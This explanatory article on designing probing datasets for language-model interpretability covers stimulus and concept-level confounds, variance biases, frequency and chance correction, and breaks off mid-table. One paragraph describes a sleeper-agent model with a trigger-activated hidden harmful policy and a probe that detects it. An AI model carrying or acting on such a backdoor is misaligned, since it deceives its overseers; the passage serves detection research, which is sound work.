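# Designing probing datasets so that candidate explanatory properties are not confounded

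## What is a probing dataset, and how can it mislead?

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network. They use it to find out whether that activity encodes a given property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true. The probing dataset is the set of labelled inputs they use to train and test the probe.

Researchers began probing language networks around 2015, and over the following years they tried to recover parts of speech, semantic roles and sentence length from them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date the busiest period of this work to 2016 to 2019. Probes are easy to run, but their results are hard to interpret. Belinkov (2021) concludes in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, that the method is more complicated than it may seem. Sharkey, Batson and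 colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, name two main challenges, which are that a probe needs carefully chosen data and that it detects correlations, whatever their cause. These are nearly the same problem, because the choice of data determines which correlations a probe can detect.

### From a sentence to a score

A language network splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the activations. In Llama-3-8B, an openly available model from Meta with 32 layers, each list holds 4,096 of them. A linear probe takes one list, h, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a prediction:

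ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here W holds the weights, b is a constant, and g converts the raw sum into a prediction, such as a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only W and b, not the network, until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built such a probe for ambition. They used short passages from Project Gutenberg e-books as templates and had a language model write sentences to the same pattern, some with ambition and some without. The ambitious sentence '"I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently' is paired with '"I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty'. The researchers checked the labels with a further prompt to a language model. They then ran all 11,854 sentences through Llama-3-8B, kept the activations at the last token and labelled them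 by whether ambition was present or absent. They used 70% of the items for training, 10% for validation and 20% for the final test. Test accuracy was well above the chance level of 50% at every layer past the input embedding.

Each input in a study like this is a stimulus, and the property that the labels record, here ambition, is the target property. In the pair of sentences above, the ambitious one contains a number and a deadline, and the other contains neither. If ambitious sentences across the dataset mention numbers and deadlines more often than the others do, a probe can score well by responding to numbers and deadlines. A property that varies with the target property in the dataset and could produce the same result is called a confound. Sharkey and colleagues mention vision networks that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers who held them up for the camera.

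Abdelwahab and colleagues used one template for both sentences of a pair and kept only pairs whose two labels came out opposite, so sentence structure reveals little about the label. Vocabulary is harder to control, because the wording has to convey ambition.

### Where the stimuli come from

Most probing studies draw on a few kinds of sources, each with its own confounds. The oldest is the annotated corpus, which is text that people wrote for other reasons and annotators labelled afterwards. In these corpora, the target property often occurs with particular words. Emotional writing often contains phrases like "I was devastated", so a probe for grief may be detecting the word *devastated*. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested this by writing 96 short scenes without emotion words, such as a kitchen table set for two with one plate untouched and an urn beside a photograph. Probes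 still separated emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly. Probes for eight separate emotions lost between 1% and 7% of their AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive item above a random negative one (chance is 0.5). This suggests that the emotion words mattered a little, mostly for telling one emotion from another.

A researcher can keep the wording constant by filling in a template. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) generated true and false statements from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", so the two classes have the same grammar and nearly the same length. But true completions are also likely ones, because people write about Paris and France together far more often than about Paris and Poland. For the city statements, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that the language model LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the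 text, and for a template of Spanish translations at 0.95. Adding "not" to the templates makes these correlations negative, at −0.63 and −0.89 respectively, because the model still assigns the highest probability to France after the words "The city of Paris is not in".

Other studies use one ready-made dataset per class. This takes little work, but it confounds the label with every other difference between the datasets. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), the labels deductive, inductive and abductive corresponded to the datasets LogiQA, ARC and αNLI. Only LogiQA and ARC offer four answer options, so a probe for abduction could succeed by detecting the number of options.

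A confounding difference can also be so small that no one would think to check for it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examines a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts in which the ChatGPT texts more often end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A single internal feature that responds mainly to punctuation separates the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends that researchers compare the probe with the strongest classifier they can build from surface differences when two sets of items define the property.

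For a property such as honesty, there may be no suitable corpus, so researchers use instructions to produce examples. They ask a model the same question twice, once after "be honest" and once after "be dishonest", and label the activations accordingly. The question is the same in both cases, so a probe can't use it to tell them apart. But the instructions differ and stay in the context, so the probe may respond to the word *dishonest*, or to the model playing a part, rather than to honesty.

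The link between a contrast and its supposed meaning can be loose, as in a case that Barez and colleagues describe. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off a hidden harmful policy. They took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered it once with yes and once with no, and used the difference between the resulting activations as a detector. It identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although the pairs can be unrelated to that behaviour. They attributed this to triggered and untriggered activations lying so far apart that many directions separate them. This separation makes detection easier, but it also means that the detector's accuracy is weak evidence that the contrast captured the idea of danger.

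Language models can write as many stimuli as a researcher needs, but their writing habits can introduce confounds. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, twelve on each of 100 topics. Every emotion was paired with the same topics, so the assigned topic could not stand in for the emotion. But if the model sets its sad stories in the rain, for example, rain and sadness become hard to separate. The researchers found that factors unrelated to emotion sometimes affected their measurements. They identified the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral transcripts and removed them, but they expect that some confounds from the dataset remain.

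Labels can also come from the network's own answers, such as whether it answered correctly or whether it refused. The researcher then can't control which items fall in each class. Questions that a model answers correctly tend to be easier and about better-known people and places, so a probe meant to detect whether the model knows the answer may respond to fame instead. If the activations come from the answer itself, the probe can also use the wording, because refusals tend to open with the same few phrases.

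### The arithmetic of reading the wrong property

Suppose that a target property A and a confound B each take two values, that each value covers half the items, and that A and B agree on a share q of the items. Suppose the probe detects B perfectly but does not detect A at all. Its output matches A only on the items where A and B agree, so its accuracy on A is q.

We can also calculate q from the correlation between A and B. If we code both properties as +1 and −1, both have mean 0 and variance 1, so their correlation r is the average of the product AB. That product is +1 on items where A and B agree and −1 on the others, so r = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and q = (1 + r)/2. A correlation of 0.9 gives 95%. Even a correlation of 0.2, which most people would call weak, gives 60%, which is enough to distinguish from chance in a test of a few hundred items. Using AUROC doesn't avoid the problem, because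 for a probe that outputs only the value of B, it also equals q, counting ties as half.

In a dataset of 1,000 items with q = 0.95, A and B are both present in 475 items and both absent in 475, and the other 50 have only one of them. A probe that detects only B can therefore predict A with 95% accuracy. Its accuracy falls when A and B agree less often, and drops to 50% in a crossed dataset, where every value of A occurs equally often with every value of B.

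| Test items | Accuracy on A of a probe that reads A | Accuracy on A of a probe that reads only B |
|---|---|---|
| Same mixture as the original dataset (q = 0.95) | 100% | 95% |
| Crossed dataset (q = 0.5) | 100% | 50% |
| Only items where A and B disagree (q = 0) | 100% | 0% |

Testing on held-out items, the standard safeguard in machine learning, catches a probe that has memorised its training items, but not one that reads property B instead of the intended property A. If A and B agree on 95% of the dataset, a random split leaves them agreeing on about 95% of both the training and test items. A probe that reads B will then be scored correct on about 190 of 200 held-out items, and the other ten or so will look like ordinary mistakes. Five-fold cross-validation has the same problem, because A and B agree at about the same rate in each of its five test sets. If A and B agree on every item,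 as when each class comes from its own dataset, there are no items on which reading B would give the wrong answer.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) gives a real example. The researchers trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M, a small language model, to distinguish professors from nurses using professional biographies. All the professors in the training data were male and all the nurses were female, so gender and profession matched on every item. On a test set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, the classifier's predictions matched profession in 61.9% of cases and gender in 87.4%.

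From those two figures, we can calculate the probe's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar combinations separately. For male professors and female nurses, an output is either right about both profession and gender or wrong about both, while for female professors and male nurses it is right about exactly one. Profession accuracy is therefore about 99% on the familiar combinations and about 25% on the unfamiliar ones. A held-out sample of the original biographies would have contained only the familiar combinations, so the probe would have appeared to detect profession almost perfectly.

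Using a bigger network does not solve this problem. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), the same test on Gemma-2-9B, a model about 130 times the size, gave 70.8% on profession, while a classifier trained on balanced biographies reached 95.7%. The activations therefore contained the profession, but training on the lopsided dataset did not favor profession over gender.

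Most datasets are less extreme, but accuracy also drops on them when researchers write test items with misleading cues. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted which capabilities a query calls for, along three axes at once. They scored 94.0% on an ordinary test set of 920 queries and 60.5% on 220 queries with misleading wording. A classifier using only the words in each query fell from 83.3% to 38.6%. The probes were still about 22 points ahead on the misleading queries, so they were probably drawing on more than vocabulary, though those queries may also have been harder in other ways. Either way, the 94.0% overstated how well the probes could identify the capabilities a query calls for.

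Marks and Tegmark came closer to what the last row of the table describes by training probes on likely and unlikely text that made no factual claims. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where probability and truth are correlated, and worse than chance on datasets where the two diverge.

Testing on a second dataset exposes a confound only if A and B disagree in that dataset. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compares probes across 40 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Accuracy varied with how similar the training and test sets were in sentence length and vocabulary, but the paper concludes that this similarity does not undo the probes' success.

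Real probes often use a mixture of A and B. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) varied q directly, using representations they had built to exclude the target concept. The probe scored about 50% at q = 0.5, as it should, but its accuracy rose with q even though the concept was still absent. They also proved that a probe may use B even when A's features alone would be enough for 100% accuracy. Training a linear classifier on separable data tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. The width of that gap depends on the few items nearest the boundary, and if B also separates those items, giving B some weight widens the gap. A probe can therefore score perfectly while partly relying on the confound. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that, in practice, probes with high accuracy often rely heavily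 on features that predict a concept but are not necessary to it.

### Two levels of confounding

In all these cases, it is unclear whether a single probe detects property A or property B. The rival property is a stimulus-level confound, meaning that it varies across the inputs of one dataset, as gender does across the biographies.

Comparisons between concepts can also mislead. Suppose probes recover concept X more accurately than concept Y, or at an earlier layer, and a researcher concludes that the network represents X more strongly. The gap could instead arise because X takes less computation to obtain from the input, occurs more often in the training data, has fewer possible values, or matters more to the network's training task. These properties are concept-level confounds because they vary across the concepts being compared.

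In Keeman's study, for example, probes told emotional scenes from neutral ones with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six models, while sorting scenes into eight emotions went slightly less well and depended partly on wording. Keeman interprets this as a sign of two separable mechanisms and supports that interpretation with experiments that alter the activations. But the first task has two classes and the second has eight, and detecting that a scene is emotional is, as Keeman also notes, the simpler computation. These differences alone would be expected to produce some gap in the scores, no matter how carefully Keeman removed emotion words from the scenes.

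Better stimuli can show that each probe detects its intended concept, X or Y, without explaining why the probe for X scored higher. More stimuli do not help either, because ten thousand sentences about two concepts still provide a comparison of only two concepts, which differ in many ways. To test whether frequency explains a gap, a researcher needs many concepts, some common and some rare.

Barez and colleagues discuss confounding alongside two other problems that are easy to mistake for it. A powerful probe may fit noise, or it may compute the property itself from other information in the activations. Researchers check for both problems with control tasks, in which they assign labels at random and test whether the probe can learn them. This check does not detect confounding, because random labels are no more related to B than to A, so a simple probe that reads B instead of A will pass.

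The network may also not use the property that the probe recovers, because activations can hold information from earlier processing that later layers ignore. This can happen with or without a confound. A researcher using the lopsided biographies could find a direction for gender that the network uses constantly and mislabel it "profession", while a well-designed dataset could yield a direction for profession that has no effect on the network's output.

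## How do simplicity, frequency and the number of values affect what a model appears to represent?

To measure how far concept-level confounds such as simplicity and frequency distort a comparison, researchers need a network that they know depends equally on several properties. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained such networks to report several statistically independent properties of their input, each through its own output. With few exceptions, the networks were more than 95% accurate on every property for new inputs, and often 100% accurate. Each property therefore determined one output, but the activations still varied far more with some properties than with others.

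### An easy and a hard property in one network

Lampinen and colleagues measured this with a regression that runs in the opposite direction from a probe, predicting the activations from the property. For a property with two values, the best prediction is the average activations of the items that share the value. R² is the share of the variation across stimuli that this prediction accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

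Here h is the list of activations for one stimulus, ĥ is the prediction from the property's value, and h̄ is the average over all stimuli. If the property has two equally common values whose average activations are a distance d apart, it contributes d²/4 to the variance. Tripling the distance therefore multiplies that contribution by nine.

In the basic experiment, a small network with four hidden layers received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1 (the paper's appendix gives 64). It had two outputs to learn:

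easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up written for neuroscientists, describes a network trained to produce an easy output and a hard one. The easy output copied one input. The hard output was 1 if the sum of four other inputs was odd and 0 if it was even. The remaining inputs were noise. A single weight is enough to copy an input, but no weighted sum of the four inputs gives the hard output, because changing any one of them always flips it. The network learned the easy property almost at once and the hard one slowly, and by the end of training it made no errors on either. In the last layer before the outputs, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for around 5%.

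The variance of the easy property kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew most while the network was improving at the hard one. So the size of the gap in variance between the two properties does not reflect how well the network computes either one. Nor does it reflect whether the network uses them. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations with and without a property, and added it to or subtracted it from the activations of individual items. They could flip every answer about the easy property without changing any answer about the hard one, and vice versa, although flipping the hard answers took a smaller change to the activations.

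### Where the gap comes from

One possible cause is that the network learns the easy property first. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training the network on the hard property alone and adding the easy one only after the network had mastered the hard one. The gap narrowed, but the easy property still dominated.

The rest of the explanation is that a network can compute a hard property in several ways. It might first count how many of W, X, Y and Z are 1, then work out whether the count is odd. Over all 16 combinations of the four inputs, the count averages 2 whether it is even or odd. A unit that tracked the count perfectly would therefore have an R² of zero for the hard property, even though the network needed the count to compute it.

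Lampinen and colleagues allowed for this by giving each of the 16 combinations of the four inputs its own label and predicting the activations from those labels, which captures any function of the inputs. A large gap remained when the network had learned both properties together. When it had learned the hard property first, the gap vanished or, in some cases, reversed slightly in favour of the hard property. Learning order and the variety of possible solutions together account for the gap in this network. But the correction requires knowing exactly which inputs matter and retraining the network in a different order, and neither is realistic for a large language model.

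A property can also look complex because of how the researcher labels it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes probes on a network that plays the board game Othello. Linear probes had trouble telling black stones from white ones, but probes that distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99% accuracy at the fourth of seven layers. The players take turns, so "black" means "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. Colour therefore combines two properties, ownership and whose turn it is, much like the odd-or-even sum. A researcher who probed only for colour might wrongly conclude that the network stores the board in a nonlinear form.

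### Rare properties and properties with many values

Lampinen and colleagues next gave a network two easy and two hard properties. One easy and one hard property were each present in 50% of the items, and the other two were each present in 10%. The network again computed all four perfectly, but the rare properties accounted for less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. The researchers point out that a network effectively gets more training on a common property and so learns it earlier.

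Part of this result follows from how variance is calculated. If a property is present in a share p of the items and the network separates its two values by a distance d, the property contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance. This is 0.25d² for a property present in 50% of items and 0.09d² for one present in 10%, so the rarer property contributes only 36% as much variance even if d is the same for both. A researcher can remove this part of the effect by measuring both properties on stimuli in which each is present half the time, and any difference that remains comes from the network.

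A property with more possible values can also account for more of the variance in a model's representations. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on English sentences generated from a small grammar. The networks had to report each sentence's tense (present or past), emotional tone (positive, neutral or negative) and structure, as well as which nouns filled particular roles and whether those nouns were singular or plural. An encoder read the sentence and a decoder wrote the answers. At the end of the encoder, sentence structure accounted for the most variance. Just before the output, the identity of the nouns accounted for the most. Noun identity, which has many possible values, accounted for far more variance than grammatical number, which has two. Tone, with three values, accounted for more than tense, with two.

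Geometry explains some of this too. Suppose the network represents k equally common values by vectors of length m at right angles to each other. The property then contributes m²(1 − 1/k) to the variance, which rises from 0.50m² for two values to 0.92m² for twelve. This is less than double, so a larger gap would need another cause. The comparison in the grammar experiment also changes more than the number of values, because naming a noun and deciding whether it is plural are different tasks. A test on images comes closer to changing only the number of values. Networks that had to name one of ten colours, textures and shapes showed stronger biases between those properties than networks that only had to sort each into two arbitrary groups.

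In transformers that classified strings of letters, properties that the network output earlier also tended to take up more variance in the decoder. The researchers shuffled the output order between training runs, so differences in the properties' difficulty could not explain this effect.

### When the bias reverses

Models often represent easy properties most strongly, but not always. In ordinary image networks, colour accounted for the most variance, as expected for a property that a single pixel can reveal. In ResNets, which have shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, shape accounted for the most, even though these networks also learned colour first and shape last. When Lampinen and colleagues added two irrelevant objects to each image and reduced the labels to two groups, colour and texture were strongest in the ResNets instead. Adding irrelevant objects could therefore change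 which property appeared strongest.

Training settings can also reverse the bias. When the small networks were trained with moderate dropout (switching off random units during training) and Adam (a widely used method for adjusting the weights), they ended up with a slight bias towards the hard property. With simpler methods than Adam, such as stochastic gradient descent, the bias still favoured the easy property. The reversal appeared only once training had fully converged, and the transformers trained on letter strings did not show it. Large models rarely train to full convergence, so Lampinen and colleagues expect them to resemble the earlier stages, when easy properties dominate. This is a reasonable guess, but their own networks were tiny by comparison. They also cite Fel and colleagues, who found compatible patterns in a larger image network.

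### Why common analyses inherit the bias

Many methods for studying activations treat variance as a sign of importance. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the next, and so on. In the basic experiment, the top two components separated the stimuli only by the easy property. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two, the network still answered the easy question perfectly. Its answers to the hard question stayed at chance until they kept at least four components. Each additional easy property they trained moved the hard one down by another component. A plot of the top two components would make such a network appear to compute only easy properties.

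Representational similarity analysis has the same weakness. It measures the distance between the activations for every pair of stimuli in each of two networks, then correlates the two lists of distances. If the easy property accounts for ten times as much variance as the hard one, it also contributes ten times as much to the average squared distance between stimuli, so the distances mostly reflect which pairs differ on the easy property. In one comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks looked more like networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs than like other networks trained on the same hard tasks. Cosine distance, which ignores the overall length of the activations, gave similar results. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) also finds that this analysis and a related one, linear centred kernel alignment, are sensitive to how far a network stretches each axis and whether it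 duplicates features.

A linear probe is less affected, because it can give a large weight to a small difference. Suppose a property's two averages lie a distance d apart along some direction, and other variation along that direction is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best probe along that direction has an accuracy of Φ(d/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d is six times σ, accuracy is 99.9%, no matter how much variance lies in other directions. A property with only 5% of the variance can therefore be decoded almost perfectly. Low-variance properties are still at a disadvantage when training penalises large weights, as it usually does, or when there are few items to learn from.

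In language models, the mismatch between variance and content can be much greater. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a few extremely large activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns, could therefore account for 99.96% of the total variance and still miss 33% of the variance outside that direction. Anyone who compares concepts by R² in such a model should first remove the dominant direction, because otherwise almost every concept will seem to explain almost none of the variance.

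### What the follow-up adds

*Representation biases* applies these results to comparisons between networks and brains. Researchers have found that very different networks predict brain activity about equally well. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this may be because the networks all learn the simplest and most common properties, which dominate their activations. They also question the usual benchmark for such predictions, which is how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. Two brains may compute the same complex property in incompatible forms, and the benchmark would then count part of the computation as noise.

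The researchers use homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it, as an extreme case. Every intermediate result stays encrypted, so a linear probe would find nothing, even though the system uses the information at every step. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and the researchers think similar limits may push brains and networks towards more readable forms.

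Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, give a mathematical reason to expect such limits. They found that two-layer linear networks can have similar activations but behave differently, or behave similarly with different activations. But networks that must keep working when their weights are slightly disturbed have to use representations specific to their task. This makes the encryption case look less typical, but it doesn't remove the bias towards easy properties, which appeared in networks that computed everything correctly.

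*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) also provides some evidence for the suggestion about brains. It reports that the most general language-model features, rather than the fine-grained ones, best predict activity in the brain's language network. But general features are not necessarily simple to compute, so this result supports the suggestion more for common properties than for simple ones.

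Lampinen and colleagues argue that the conclusions researchers draw are biased, whether or not "bias" is the right word for the differences in variance themselves. Those differences come from real differences between the properties and affect, for example, how large a push it takes to change an answer. They see no easy fix in a new metric, because one that ignored variance would treat noise and signal as equally important, and in their simple network all but two dimensions are ultimately irrelevant to the output. Experiments that alter activations are more convincing, but researchers usually choose what to alter by looking at the strongest signals. They mainly recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, then checking which parts the known representations fail to explain.

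### Frequency in language models

Simplicity and frequency are hard to separate in natural text because simple patterns are often common. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, raises the possibility that their apparent preference for simplicity is a preference for whatever occurs most often in the data. To study the effect of frequency in a language model, researchers need to know what data it was trained on.

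In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) chose three models whose training text is public: OLMo with 1 billion parameters, OLMo with 7 billion, and GPT-J with 6 billion. They started with 25 types of fact, such as the capital of a country or the instrument of a musician, and dropped one because 74% of its answers were "Antarctica". For the OLMo models, they searched about 2 trillion tokens and counted how often each subject appeared in the same training sequence as its answer. They made these counts for eight stages of training so they could compare the text a model had been trained on so far with what it represented at that point.

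For each type of fact, they tested whether one linear formula could lead from subject to answer:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s holds the middle-layer activations for the subject, such as Miles Davis, and o holds the final activations from which the model produces "trumpet". They estimated W and b from eight examples, then used the formula to edit s so that the model would produce another answer, such as "guitar". The causality score is the share of edits that worked, and they took a high score as evidence of a linear representation.

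The causality score correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and answer occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the answer alone. Average scores exceeded 0.9 once subjects and answers had occurred together about 1,000 times in the larger OLMo, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo. In the OLMo models, it made little difference at what stage of training they reached that number. If a model appears to have a clean linear representation for capitals but not for constellations, the reason may therefore be how often the subjects and answers occur together in the training text.

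Models also answer questions about common facts more accurately, so the linear formula might depend on accuracy, with frequency only a cause of accuracy. Merullo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 for accuracy, measured after five worked examples, against 0.82 for frequency. They did not hold accuracy constant, but those two figures are enough for a rough check. The correlation between causality score (C) and frequency (F) that remains after a linear adjustment for accuracy (T) is

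r(CF·T) = (r(CF) − r(CT) r(FT)) / √((1 − r(CT)²)(1 − r(FT)²))

With r(CF) = 0.82 and r(CT) = 0.74, the result is at least 0.52, whatever the correlation between frequency and accuracy. So if both figures describe the same set of measurements, accuracy does not account for the whole association. Some individual cases are consistent with this. For the constellations of stars, the larger OLMo got 84% of the answers right, but its causality score was only 44%, and each star occurred with its constellation only about 21 times on average. For foods and their countries of origin, the score reached 65% at one stage while accuracy was 42%. But in the final model, score and accuracy differed by only 11 percentage points on average, so most types of fact do little to separate the two.

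The 24 types of fact also differ in ways other than frequency. The common ones are often about countries and companies, and the rare ones about stars and people's mothers. They may also differ in how many answers are possible or how often people write the fact in the same words. On eight other commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation with frequency fell to 0.42, possibly because co-occurrence poorly measures how often text expresses such facts. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because supporting one would require retraining models on altered text.

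*Convergent Evolution* (2026) tests how the frequency of numbers in text affects the way language models represent them. Models represent numbers partly through repeating patterns, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and a pattern with period 10 could easily be mistaken for a representation of the last digit. The researchers trained models on 10 billion tokens of text in which they had replaced the numbers with others drawn at random, keeping each number about as common as before. This destroyed any information about which numbers occur together. The periodic patterns still appeared, so the frequencies of the numbers were enough to produce them. However, scores on a stricter measure, which tests whether models arrange numbers by their remainder after division, fell as the researchers removed more information about context. Frequency can therefore produce some of the evidence for a representation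 without producing the representation itself.

Frequency can also distort comparisons between concepts that require the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews earlier findings that rare words occupy a distinct region of the activations in BERT, an older language model, and that this distorts similarity scores. It also reviews findings that models copy rare tokens less reliably than common ones, although copying follows the same rule for both.

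### Comparing scores across numbers of values

Frequency and simplicity affect what the network learns. The number of values also affects the score itself, even if the network treats two properties identically. For k equally common values, the basic quantities change as follows.

| Values (k) | Chance accuracy (1/k) | Label entropy (log₂ k) | Class directions (k − 1) | Items per value in a set of 1,200 |
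|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 1.00 bits | 1 | 600 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 1.58 bits | 2 | 400 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 3.00 bits | 7 | 150 |
| 12 | 8.3% | 3.58 bits | 11 | 100 |

Label entropy is the amount of information needed to specify the value. A property with k values has k − 1 class directions, because the average activations of the k classes, measured from their common centre, span at most k − 1 dimensions. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 activations at each token and layer, so a probe for a two-valued property has to learn one direction, which takes 4,096 weights. A probe for a twelve-valued property has to learn eleven directions, which takes about 45,000 weights, and a dataset of the same size has a sixth as many items for each value.

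The usual correction is for chance. Suppose that a probe identifies the value on a share s of the items and guesses on the others. Its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/k. With s = 0.6, that gives 80% for two values and 63% for twelve, although the probe recognises the same share of items in both cases. Solving for s gives the corrected score:

s = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

If a property's k values are not equally common, always guessing the most common one is right more than 1/k of the time, so the baseline accuracy should be that value's share of the items. For a binary property present in 10% of items, this baseline is 90%, and the label entropy is only 0.47 bits.

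In practice, activations are usually noisy, rather than fully informative for some items and uninformative for the rest, so each additional value gives the probe another chance to make a mistake. Suppose that a probe gives each value a score with independent, normally distributed noise and picks the value with the highest score. Suppose also that the probe can tell any two values apart 90% of the time. Any pair of values is then equally easy to distinguish in both of the properties below.

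| Measure | 2 values | 12 values |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on any two values | 90% | 90% |
| Raw accuracy | 90% | 58% |
| Accuracy corrected for chance | 80% | 54% |
| Information recovered | 0.53 bits | 1.15 bits |
| Share of label entropy recovered | 53% | 32% |

The two-valued property scores higher on raw accuracy, even after correcting for chance, but the probe recovers more information about the twelve-valued one. These figures are all correct but measure different things, so a ranking of concepts can depend on which one the researcher reports. The most direct solution is to give every concept the same number of values, for example by testing the twelve-valued property on two values at a time and averaging the results. The training set should then also contain the same number of items for each value.

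AUROC solves only part of the problem. If the researcher scores each of k values against all the others, AUROC's chance level is 0.5 whatever k is. But the others are a mixture of k − 1 groups, some of which may closely resemble the target. Keeman's probes separated emotional scenes from neutral ones slightly better than they separated eight emotions. Both scores had the same chance level, but the eight-way task had more alternatives to each label.

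### Which of two aligned properties does a probe learn?

These differences between properties also affect what a probe learns when a dataset confounds them. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on their networks' activations, using labels that the easy and the hard property predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on the two properties about equally when both predicted the label only weakly, but relied much more on the easy one when both predicted it strongly, even though the network had already computed both.

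Other experiments have measured this preference for 37 properties of text, including language, tone, sycophancy and whether a passage contains falsehoods. Language models wrote passages on shared topics with every combination of two properties. The researchers then trained a probe to distinguish only two of the four combinations, such as Spanish code and English prose, which it could do using either language or content. They tested the probe on Spanish prose and English code, where the two properties give opposite answers. They ran 1,326 of these tests using activations from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

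A single number for each property, which the researchers call its feature strength, predicts most of the outcomes, much as chess ratings predict who will win a game. The researchers predicted the winner of each pair using strengths estimated from all the other pairs, and were right for 96.5% of pairs. Language and spelling with digits in place of letters were among the strongest properties. Falsehood, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest. The ranking was almost the same in four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99.

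For a simple probe, the reason follows from the geometry. Let u be half the difference between the average activations with and without property A, and let v be the same for property B. The probe trains on one group centred at u + v and another at −u − v, measured from the overall average. If it uses the difference between the groups, its direction is u + v. A new item with A but not B lies on average at u − v, so its score is

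(u + v) · (u − v) = ‖u‖² − ‖v‖²

The probe follows whichever property moves the activations further. For a property present in half the items, ‖u‖² equals d²/4, the variance that Lampinen and colleagues measured. If one property takes up ten times as much variance as another, the probe therefore follows it, even if the researcher meant to study the other one. The formula also explains why the probes follow language so strongly. They used activations averaged over a whole passage, and switching to Spanish changes nearly every word, while a lie may depend on only a few.

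More extreme examples of the weaker property did not stop the probe from following the stronger one, even when the researchers made every sentence in the false passages an outrageous lie. Across all the properties they intensified, the probe's log-odds moved by only about 0.2 on average, compared with margins of 5 to 20 when one property clearly won. Telling the model in the prompt which property to attend to also barely helped the probes, though it often worked when the researchers trained the whole model instead. The geometry does not depend on the exact figures, which deserve some caution because an AI system did most of the work and the researchers did not review its code in detail.

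Adding counterexamples did help, and the effect depended on their number rather than their share of the dataset. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) suggests why this might be so for networks. It treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, which consists of a rule plus whatever the rule fails to predict. If two properties agree on every item, the rules based on them predict the labels equally well, so the simpler rule gives the shorter description however large the dataset is. Each counterexample lengthens the description that uses the simpler rule, and with enough of them the more complex rule gives the shorter description.

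## Does decoding a property show that the model needs it for its task?

A probe may also score high because the property is relevant to the network's task. If the task depends on verb tense, training should lead the network to represent tense. Conversely, researchers have often taken a successful probe for tense as evidence that the network relies on tense. Testing that inference requires a network trained on a task for which tense is useless.

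### Training data in which a property cannot help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained such networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They started with MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 training pairs, and kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help a network predict the answer. They built one similar dataset with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally large samples of MultiNLI in which the property varied.

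The networks were types common before transformers. One added up the vectors for a sentence's words, and the others were LSTMs, which read a sentence word by word. The researchers froze each network and trained a small nonlinear probe on sentences covering both values of the property. They put each word that carried the label, such as a particular verb, in either the training set or the test set but not both, so the probe could not succeed by memorising those words.

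Across all the networks, holding a property constant lowered probe accuracy by at most 2.6 percentage points and sometimes raised it slightly. The table gives the results for an LSTM that averages its activations over the sentence. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Initial word vectors | Property during training | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
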